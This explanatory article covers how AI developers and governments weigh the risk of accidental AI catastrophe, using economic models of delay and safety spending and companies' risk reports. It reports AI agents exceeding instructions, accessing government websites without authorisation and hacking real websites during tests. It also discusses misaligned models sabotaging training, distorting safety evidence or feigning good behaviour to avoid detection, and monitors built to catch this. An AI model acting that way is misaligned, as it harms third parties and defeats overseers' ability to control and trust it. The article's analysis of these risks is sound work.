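# How AI developers and governments decide how much risk of accidental catastrophe to accept

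## What does it mean to accept a risk of accidental AI catastrophe?

Accepting a risk of accidental AI catastrophe means building, using or releasing an AI system while some chance remains that it will cause enormous harm that nobody intended. A developer can instead hold a system back, as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did on 28 September 2026 with a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems told the Associated Press the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

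Every company that trains frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) has a limit on how much risk of accidental catastrophe it will accept, even if nobody there has written it down. Governments set such a limit when they regulate AI, and in effect also when they leave the decision to the companies.

### Accident and misuse

Accident risk is the chance that an AI system causes serious harm that neither its developer nor its user intended, whereas misuse risk is the chance that a person deliberately uses a system to cause such harm. Accidents range from ordinary faults to misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes accidents as "malfunctions" and treats malicious use separately. The severe malfunctions it covers include loss of control, in which AI systems operate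 outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

An accident differs from misuse in that nobody intended it, but the model's abilities may be the same in both cases. Shortly before it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. This was an accident, but if a user had told an agent to break in, the same skill would have been misused.

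*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. One category covers people who use AI as a weapon. Another covers dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyber-offence and self-proliferation, which can cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or simple failure, so it includes both deliberate and accidental harm.

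A company releases a model with all its capabilities at once, so a single decision often has to cover the risks of both accident and misuse. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explicitly judges these risks together in the Risk Report it publishes every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The report covers help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems and the automation of AI research, and it explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The evidence for each risk is different, however. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not protect against a model that tampers with its developer's code.

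### What counts as a catastrophe

Definitions of catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude. Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no numerical threshold. It deals separately with statutes such as California's SB 53, which set specific, lower thresholds. Saeri and colleagues told their experts to treat a harm as catastrophic if it exceeded one million deaths or $100 billion in losses, or if it was intangible but civilisation-scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They concede that these thresholds may not be equivalent, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

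The estimated probability of catastrophe depends heavily on how it is defined. For each of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophe by late 2030 at 5% or more, even assuming that companies and governments make sensible efforts to prevent it. Earlier forecasting tournaments, one of which defined catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The definition probably does not explain the whole gap, since different people took part and answered different questions, but Saeri and colleagues name it as a reason.

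Accidents raise a further difficulty, because the first serious event may kill nobody at the time and go unnoticed. Anthropic is concerned that misaligned systems could carry out sabotage that leaves the odds of a later global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially higher". It thinks this concern is most likely to apply, in the near term, to models that AI companies use heavily in their own work. Such a model could manipulate how the company trains its successors, or distort the evidence that staff use to judge whether it is safe.

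### Estimate, tolerance and choice

Deciding whether to accept a risk involves a risk estimate and a risk tolerance. A risk estimate is a judgement, in words or numbers, of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Safety engineers commonly multiply likelihood by severity, so that a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths counts as 100 expected deaths. Risk tolerance is the most risk that a decision-maker is willing to accept. Testing can improve the estimate but cannot determine the tolerance, which depends on what people value and who they think it is acceptable to put in danger.

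The third part is deciding what to do, given the estimated risk and the tolerance for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the steps in established safety standards. An organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then estimates the risk and compares the estimate with those criteria. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and estimates again, repeating this until the risk is acceptable or it abandons the release. An AI developer has roughly the following options, several of which are also open to a government that can order or encourage them.

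| Choice | What it does about accident risk |
|---|---|
| Test longer | Gives staff more time to find faults before anyone relies on the model |
| Add safeguards | Limits what the model can reach, or helps people catch bad behaviour in time |
| Delay or pause training | Puts off the existence of a more capable model until safeguards are ready |
| Delay release | Keeps the model from outside users, though the developer may still run it |
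| Restrict access | Starts with a small group of users, or keeps the model on the developer's own servers |
| Halt or recall | Ends the use of a model whose risk proves too high |
| Prepare earlier | Builds monitoring, security and emergency plans before a model needs them |

Some of these choices protect less than they seem to. Delaying a release works fairly well against misuse by the public, since outsiders need access before they can do harm. But accident risk can begin earlier, when the developer starts using the model inside the company. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make that decision than about how they approve public releases. Developers also cannot recall a model once they have published its weights, the numbers that make it run, because anyone can keep a copy.

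The risk that a decision-maker is asked to accept can be described as residual or marginal. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards are in place, and marginal risk is what one system adds to the risk that would exist anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model without safeguards would have a 20 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and that safeguards prevent three quarters of those cases. The residual risk is then 5 in 10,000. If competitors' models already create a risk of 40 in 10,000, and some of the new model's customers would otherwise have used one of those, the release might raise the total only to 43 in 10,000, which is a marginal risk of 3 in 10,000.

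Both figures are correct, but a company that wants to go ahead will prefer the second. If ten developers reason this way one after another, each adding 3 in 10,000, the total risk rises from 40 to 70 in 10,000, though no single increase looked large. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this drift and note that developers do not share a baseline. Some compare a model with human performance, others with their own previous model or a competitor's. Anthropic accepts arguments based on marginal risk, but with conditions. It commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk other developers' systems already pose.

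### Who decides, and who bears the harm

Inside a company, the decision usually rests with a few people. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the Risk Report and collect internal criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with development or deployment. Afterward, they tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on the board. The decision needs approval from both the board and the trust only if marginal risk plays a major role in the case for proceeding.

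Legislators decide what duties developers have, and regulators apply them. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration even sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than leaving that to aircraft makers. AI developers have had much more freedom. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described their risk management as still largely voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to turn some practices into law.

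The people who would suffer most from an AI catastrophe are mostly not the ones deciding how much risk to accept. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues rated how vulnerable different groups were to each of 24 AI risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated AI users and affected members of the public 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and developers typically 3 or 4, mainly because of liability, regulation and damage to their reputations. They rated the public's responsibility much lower, at 2 or 3, and that of governments and developers of general-purpose AI at 4 or 5. These are opinions about AI risks in general, many of them far from catastrophic, but they fit the pattern economists call moral hazard, in which those who take a risk do not bear all of its consequences.

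The earlier example shows how this can change a decision. Suppose, ignoring competitors, that the release would earn the company $2 billion and give its customers another $1 billion of value beyond what they pay, while a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion. At a residual risk of 5 in 10,000, the expected loss is $5 billion, which exceeds the $3 billion of gains, so the world would be better off without the release. But the company's owners can lose at most what the company is worth. If that is $500 billion, their expected loss is $250 million, against a gain of $2 billion. Even if they estimated the risk perfectly and reported it honestly, they would still have a financial reason to proceed.

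Interviews with people who build AI agents suggest that such incentives affect daily work. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 22 of 35 developers said that measures against risk added to engineering costs, and the work was hard to justify when its benefits were abstract and its costs were concrete. Developers often met more obstacles than encouragement unless they could connect a risk to the product's success. They were discussing commercial products, not global disasters, but a catastrophe that has never happened is presumably even harder to connect to a product's success. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and it recommends stronger incentives and accountability as well as better methods.

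The gap is only partial, because the public shares in the gains, through better medicine for example, and the people who run AI companies would be exposed to a global catastrophe like everyone else. Caution can also benefit a company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose the company for its responsible practices, and that competitors took more interest in those practices once candidates told them this. He also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead. He has an obvious interest in this account, and in the same essay he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

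In other dangerous industries, too, the people who make decisions about a risk are often not the people exposed to it. Airline passengers, for example, do not design the aircraft they fly in. Saeri and colleagues observe that mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and a public expectation of very low risk narrow the gap between the two groups in those industries, and that the equivalents for AI are new or missing. National law would cover only part of the problem, because a government answers to its own citizens, while an AI catastrophe could harm people in every country.

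### A risk that is partly chosen

Developers' choices partly determine the risk of an AI catastrophe, so it isn't a fixed quantity that experts measure and leaders then accept or refuse. Amodei, who rejects the idea that the odds are set in advance, thinks the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks good choices can make the risk very small, though never zero. Even if he is too optimistic about how small it can get, those choices still affect it.

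Saeri and colleagues asked each expert for two sets of probabilities, one for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and one for a world that makes pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address them. The average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misalignment over five years was about 17% in the first case and 9% in the second. For dangerous capabilities, it was about 22% and 12%. These figures are the experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies. The researchers also kept the description of the second case short, so the experts may have had quite different measures in mind.

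An estimate such as "a 9% chance of catastrophe from misalignment" is incomplete unless it specifies who will take which precautions. Two people who give different figures may agree about the technology but disagree about what companies and governments will do. A developer also cannot determine a model's risk first and then choose how long to test it, because the length of testing affects the risk. It has to compare plans by their estimated risks and their downsides.

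The condition also has to hold after the decision. If a company releases a model because it considers the risk acceptable with monitoring, and later cuts the monitoring back, the old risk estimate no longer applies. Anthropic's policy addresses this by committing the company either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy departures, generally in a later report.

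## How much delay or safety spending does a given risk estimate justify?

Because precautions change the risk, a developer has to decide how many of them are worth their cost. The simplest case is a company that has a system ready to launch and could spend one more month making it safer. It should keep delaying as long as the fall in the probability of catastrophe from one more month, multiplied by the value at stake, exceeds the cost of that month:

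[p(t) − p(t + 1)] × V > C

Here t is the number of months the company has already waited, and p(t) is the probability of catastrophe if it launches then, so the bracket is how much one more month would reduce that probability. V is how much better a successful launch would be than a catastrophe. C is the loss from waiting that month, in the same units as V. It includes the loss from benefits arriving later and any harm that an earlier launch would have prevented.

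### A worked example

Suppose safety work removes a constant share r of the remaining risk, p(t), each month. Another month of work then reduces the risk by r × p(t), and is worthwhile while that reduction is greater than C/V, the monthly cost as a share of what is at stake.

One possible value for C/V comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would prevent nearly all of their deaths if it went well. At that rate about 1 person in 480 dies each month, so a month of delay costs roughly 0.2% of the lives at stake. With that cost, the rule gives these delays:

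| Starting risk | Safety work removes 1% of remaining risk a month | 5% a month | 30% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 2 months |
| 10% | No delay | 18 months | 8 months |

If a month's delay loses 0.2% of what is at stake, then at a starting risk of 0.1%, even removing the whole risk in a month would gain only half of what the delay loses. At a starting risk of 1%, the first month has to remove more than a fifth of the risk to justify the delay. At 10%, if a month of work reduces the risk only to 9.9%, the rule favours launching at once. Someone who objects to that result has to argue that a month's delay loses less than 0.2% of what is at stake, that safety work removes more than 1% of the risk each month, or that nobody should launch such a system at all. The fastest safety work also leads to a shorter delay than work at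 a moderate pace, because the developer finishes the useful part sooner.

Applying the rule one month at a time can mislead. If a set of tests takes three months to produce anything useful, the first month fails the rule even though the three months together might pass it easily. A developer should therefore compare whole plans as well as single months.

The downsides of a month's delay also include the risk that continues during it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan distinguishes "state hazard", the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, from "step hazard", the danger of moving to a stronger one. Gan points out that a pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. A company that postpones its next model is still running the current one, and a competitor that doesn't pause adds to the danger.

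### Wealth against survival

The value at stake is harder to settle, because it involves comparing prosperity with survival. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, does this with standard tools from economics. Charles Jones, of Stanford, imagines an AI that raises consumption per person by 10% a year, against about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of using it also carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it, and another year is worthwhile as long as

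δ × v < g

where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If δ is 1%, another year costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and brings 10%, so society should use the AI. If δ is 2%, the cost is 12% and society shouldn't even start. Jones calls these two risk levels "completely made up".

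If society does start, the value of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar does less for them. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, or log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

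The acceptable risk depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If running the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, log utility (γ = 1) favours running it for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, at a one-in-three total risk of extinction. With γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, the total risk is 2%.

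Jones then considers an AI that poses a one-time risk when adopted, and calculates the highest risk at which adopting it is better than never having it. He also considers the possibility that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10%, and death rates halve |
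|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption hardly raises the acceptable risk, because wellbeing has a ceiling. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk a great deal, because lower death rates are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as extinction risk. People accept one chance of dying to reduce another, so the falling value of extra money doesn't affect the tradeoff.

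The higher of the two curvature assumptions seems more believable here, because under log utility any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. But his cut-offs compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, so a developer can't use them alone to decide when to launch. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further before applying calculations like his. If another six months would cut the risk from 29% to 15%, for example, a 29% cut-off wouldn't justify launching now.

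*The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in his code had produced the wrong optimum, and that the corrected results included a pause in some cases where the original results had none.

### Spending money to reduce the risk

A government can also spend money to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that advanced AI is coming and calculates what share of a country's income should go toward making it safer. He starts from the value of a statistical life, the figure government agencies use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use a figure of about that size.

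On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. Average output per person in the United States is about $85,000 a year, so this is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, people could reasonably pay 5–10% of their income every year to remove it. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, although he doesn't think 4% was necessarily the right amount.

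That arithmetic assumes the money eliminates the risk, but in the full model, spending removes only part of it. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, about $13,000 per person per year at today's output, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

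| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |

When spending is more effective, the best amount can be lower, as in the last row, because a smaller sum achieves most of the possible reduction in risk. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including starting risks between 0 and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in a third, typically because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

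Jones's conclusion that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios is easier to believe than the 15.8% figure. No one has evidence on what spending a year's GDP on safety research would achieve, and there are surely too few trained researchers to use a sixth of national income well. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also conclude that society is significantly underinvesting in AI safety, even under log utility, the assumption that justified the most risk in Jones's earlier work.

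One economist accepted a 29% risk of extinction in one paper and recommended spending a sixth of GDP to remove a third of a percentage point of risk in another. The two results are compatible, just as a patient might agree to an operation with a high death rate because the alternative is worse, and still pay a great deal for a better surgeon.

### Irreversible harm and learning

Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody does any safety work, because people may learn over time how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back and will continue to suffer the damage.

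When nobody knows whether a technology will cause a disaster, each year without signs of one makes it less likely. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that the danger of a disastrous technology becomes apparent after ten years on average. After ten years without such signs, they should lower their estimate to about 27%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector should adopt a new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster striking now, multiplied by the chance that the sector can't switch back and by the lasting damage that would follow. If every sector could switch back freely, the expected loss would be zero and society should adopt the technology wherever it was more productive. The case for waiting therefore depends on the risk that adoption can't be reversed. Acemoglu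 and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to withdraw even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

In this model, adoption should begin in the sectors with the least potential for harm and stay slow until people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming, after which it can speed up. A faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster improvement then means greater harm if things go wrong, while a short delay takes little away from the benefits, most of which lie far in the future. Greater promise can therefore be a reason for patience, although companies often argue that the promise of AI is a reason to hurry.

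Acemoglu and Lensman are mainly concerned with misuse, but their mathematics doesn't depend on whether the harm is intended. A more serious difficulty in applying their model to accidents is that a year without accidents from one AI system is weak evidence about the safety of its more capable successor. They also assume that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. If society learns mostly through use, that strengthens the case for starting early on a small scale, but not for adopting the technology everywhere at once.

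Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that in many scenarios, making developers pay for harm afterward works better than restricting them in advance. That seems right for harms a company can afford to pay for, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

### The people who die in the meantime

The strongest case against long delays is that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. His calculation counts only people alive today.

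Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left to live. He assumes that if a launch succeeds, everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when x is below about 97%.

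This is another now-or-never comparison, and Bostrom goes on to let the developer wait while safety improves. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is now the continuous yearly rate at which the risk falls. This is the monthly rule again with a small correction, since people who die during the delay would have faced the risk of the launch anyway. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the formula favours launching at a risk of about 19%. If it removes 50% a year, the figure is 3.4%, and at 90% a year it is 1%. The delays that follow are often short, but not always:

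| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Several other assumptions lengthen or shorten the wait. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because the extra centuries of life count for less while the danger of dying soon counts for almost as much as before. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, discounting future years at 3% changes the best policy from an immediate launch to a 29-year delay. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best policy is again an immediate launch. Effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence would justify a longer wait, while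 a shorter one would be justified if near-superintelligent systems made the world more dangerous. People's interests also differ, because an old or seriously ill person has less time to wait for a safer launch than a healthy young adult.

The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Bostrom favors moving quickly until a system is ready and slowly afterward, because he expects safety work to go fastest just after that point, when researchers can study the system itself instead of its predecessors. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first three or four months, at 25% for the following year and more slowly after that. The best pause is then 3.6 months if the system starts with a 5% risk, and 1.3 years if it starts with 20%.

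He also adds safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't, rather than launch on a fixed date. Testing improved the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios, sometimes by lengthening the average delay and sometimes by shortening it.

These results depend on what a successful launch would bring. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the now-or-never limit would drop from 97% to 33%. Each month of delay would also do about a third as much harm, so with safety work removing 10% of the risk a year, the launch point would fall from 19% to roughly 6%. Bostrom doesn't offer the paper as a policy recommendation. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, and notes that he has left future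 generations out of the analysis.

### Future generations

Leaving out people who may live in the far future changes the answer more than any other choice in Bostrom's paper. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this omission especially striking because Bostrom's earlier work helped establish the importance of those people. In 2013, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives.

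On that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would be worth at least 100 million lives. A month of delay would mean about 5 million deaths, at 170,000 a day. Under the monthly rule, a month's delay would therefore be justified if it reduced the risk by one in two billion. If only existing people count, the delay has to reduce the risk by about one in 500.

Waiting forever would be wrong, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the risk from launching advanced AI with the background risk that continues until then. If only the long-term future matters, society should stop waiting when another month would raise the chance of a successful launch by no more than the monthly chance of catastrophe from other causes. Binder was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could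 be rational for humanity to accept, and found that selfish actors should be willing to accept even more.

Suppose, for illustration, that the background risk is 0.02% a month. Each month of waiting then loses a tenth as much as in the first worked example. With a 1% starting risk and safety work that removes 5% of it a month, the best delay rises from nothing to 18 months. With a 10% starting risk and safety work that removes only 1% a month, it rises from nothing to more than 13 years. But if safety work removes 30% a month, the best delay for a 10% starting risk rises only from 8 months to 15. The moral disagreement therefore changes the best delay most when safety research is slow.

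Giving more weight to future people could also make a risk more acceptable, since they too would benefit from longer lives. When Jones did this in his first paper, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2. But if AI also halved death rates, the highest acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%. That increase again comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If the alternative is to wait ten years for a safer launch, later generations lose very little by waiting and have strong reason to prefer the delay.

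Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the argument from future generations implies humanity should reduce existential risk even if people alive today must make extreme sacrifices, which a democratic government could not adopt as its policy. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Jones's 2025 model supports them, since the best level of spending in its baseline is 15.8% of GDP even though future generations get no weight. Including future people equal in number to today's population raises that to 29.5%, a large increase but far smaller than the million-fold change in the monthly rule.

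Bostrom has defended his narrower approach as one part of a more complex moral view, worth studying by itself before combining it with the other parts. That is reasonable for research, but a government would need the combined answer, and even modest concern for future people considerably strengthens the case for waiting.

Häggström also argues, without appealing to future people, that anyone planning to build superintelligence should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey. The models by Jones and Bostrom treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. They may regard extinction as worse than the sum of the individual deaths, which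 could lower the acceptable risk.

### Which inputs matter most

The best length of delay usually depends most on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. In Bostrom's basic model with a 50% starting risk, raising the rate of safety progress from 1% to 10% a year increases the best delay from zero to more than nine years. The starting risk matters less when safety progress is fast. With progress of 50% a year, raising the starting risk from 20% to 95% extends the best delay only from 2.6 to 4.8 years.

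There is little evidence about the probability of catastrophe, which public argument concentrates on, and even less about the speed of safety progress. Gan observes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger. He uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose worked example has a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed for 18 months. He finds that if safety research is less than 57% as productive as those judgements imply, no regulator can both keep the risk near 1% a month and avoid delaying any advance by more than a year.

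Gan proposes doing safety research first and then resuming development at its normal pace. If safety research is only just productive enough for one version of this strategy to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. If safety research is as productive as the forecasters' judgements imply, the version that loses customers the least value starts with seven and a half months of safety work, and they lose 4.1%. If the company paused development and only used its computers to serve more customers, it would add nothing to safety knowledge.

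When the main benefit of AI is wealth, the acceptable risk depends most on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra wealth loses value as people get richer. When AI might also extend lives, the size of that extension becomes more important. The level of risk matters most near a break-even point. In Jones's first model, with log utility, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% cuts the best period of AI use from 40 years to zero. In his spending model, lowering the ten-year risk from 1% to 0.1% cuts the best safety budget from 15.8% of GDP to zero. Current methods of estimating AI risk are far too imprecise to distinguish between such risk levels.

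## How do developers estimate the risk that their own systems cause a catastrophe?

Developers usually describe this risk in words such as "very low" or "low". No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so they cannot calculate a failure rate from past events, as aviation regulators can by counting crashes. They instead argue for their estimates using tests of what a model can do, tests and monitoring of how it behaves, and experience with models already in use.

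### Ability, behaviour and experience

Developers can sometimes rule out a danger by testing what a model can do. For example, a model that can't finish a long technical task unaided can't secretly redirect a company's research. Anthropic measures how close its models are to replacing its researchers by giving the models technical problems that its staff have already solved and counting how often the models find the cause. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the company's August 2026 report, that its strongest internal model scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, a model from April. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%.

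Such tests become less useful as models improve. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of the internal model than in earlier ones because its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer registered gains in ability. Once models can do most of the tasks in the tests, the case for safety has to depend more on how the models behave.

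Behaviour tests put a model in a situation where breaking a rule would help it finish its task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which staff gave models very hard hacking exercises and placed an easier but forbidden target nearby. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' work and had a monitor flag any action that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. The monitor never flagged either model for acting on a broader misaligned plan.

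These counts measure everyday misbehaviour, while a catastrophe would probably require something much rarer. When an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. The monitor found no actions serving a misaligned plan in 54,218 replayed tasks, so the true rate could still be as high as roughly 1 in 18,000. At that rate, if employees gave the model ten million such tasks a year, it would take more than 500 such actions. This limit assumes that the replayed tasks are typical and that the monitor recognises such an action when it occurs. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its tests doesn't show that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

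Deployment provides far more trials. Anthropic reasons that months of heavy use would have exposed consistently harmful aims in its earlier models. It says nobody saw warning signs, so a new model trained in a similar way is unlikely to have such aims. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company gave this reasoning less weight for Mythos Preview because the model's abilities had jumped further than in previous releases. It also accepted that a misaligned model could in principle behave well for many months to avoid getting caught, but thought this very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview.

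### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic combines this evidence in its Risk Reports, which cover all its models, including those it uses only internally. It began with a trial run in October 2025. The rating for misalignment then changed as follows:

| Date | Main models assessed | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
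| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial assessment of the risk that misaligned models would act in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had no consistent dangerous goals and wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. Anthropic's staff already used the model heavily for coding and producing training data.

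In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but the model was also much more capable and worked with less supervision. The company had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors were a significant danger with Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable models. In June, the summary of the document accompanying Mythos 5 and Fable 5 first gave the risk as "low". Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match the main text.

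Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then reviewed its own past tests. According to Mowshowitz, models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 test runs, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic had noticed none of this at the time. It still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but it had become less certain of them.

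The two ratings also cover somewhat different ranges of accidents. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes by a model in a particularly high-stakes situation. From April, it excluded "honest mistakes" and considered only misaligned behaviour. The August rating is higher even though it covers a narrower range of accidents, and it isn't an estimate of accident risk as a whole. Mowshowitz considers this exclusion serious because much of the harm in the OpenAI incident was a side effect of models pursuing their assigned tasks.

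### The argument behind the August rating

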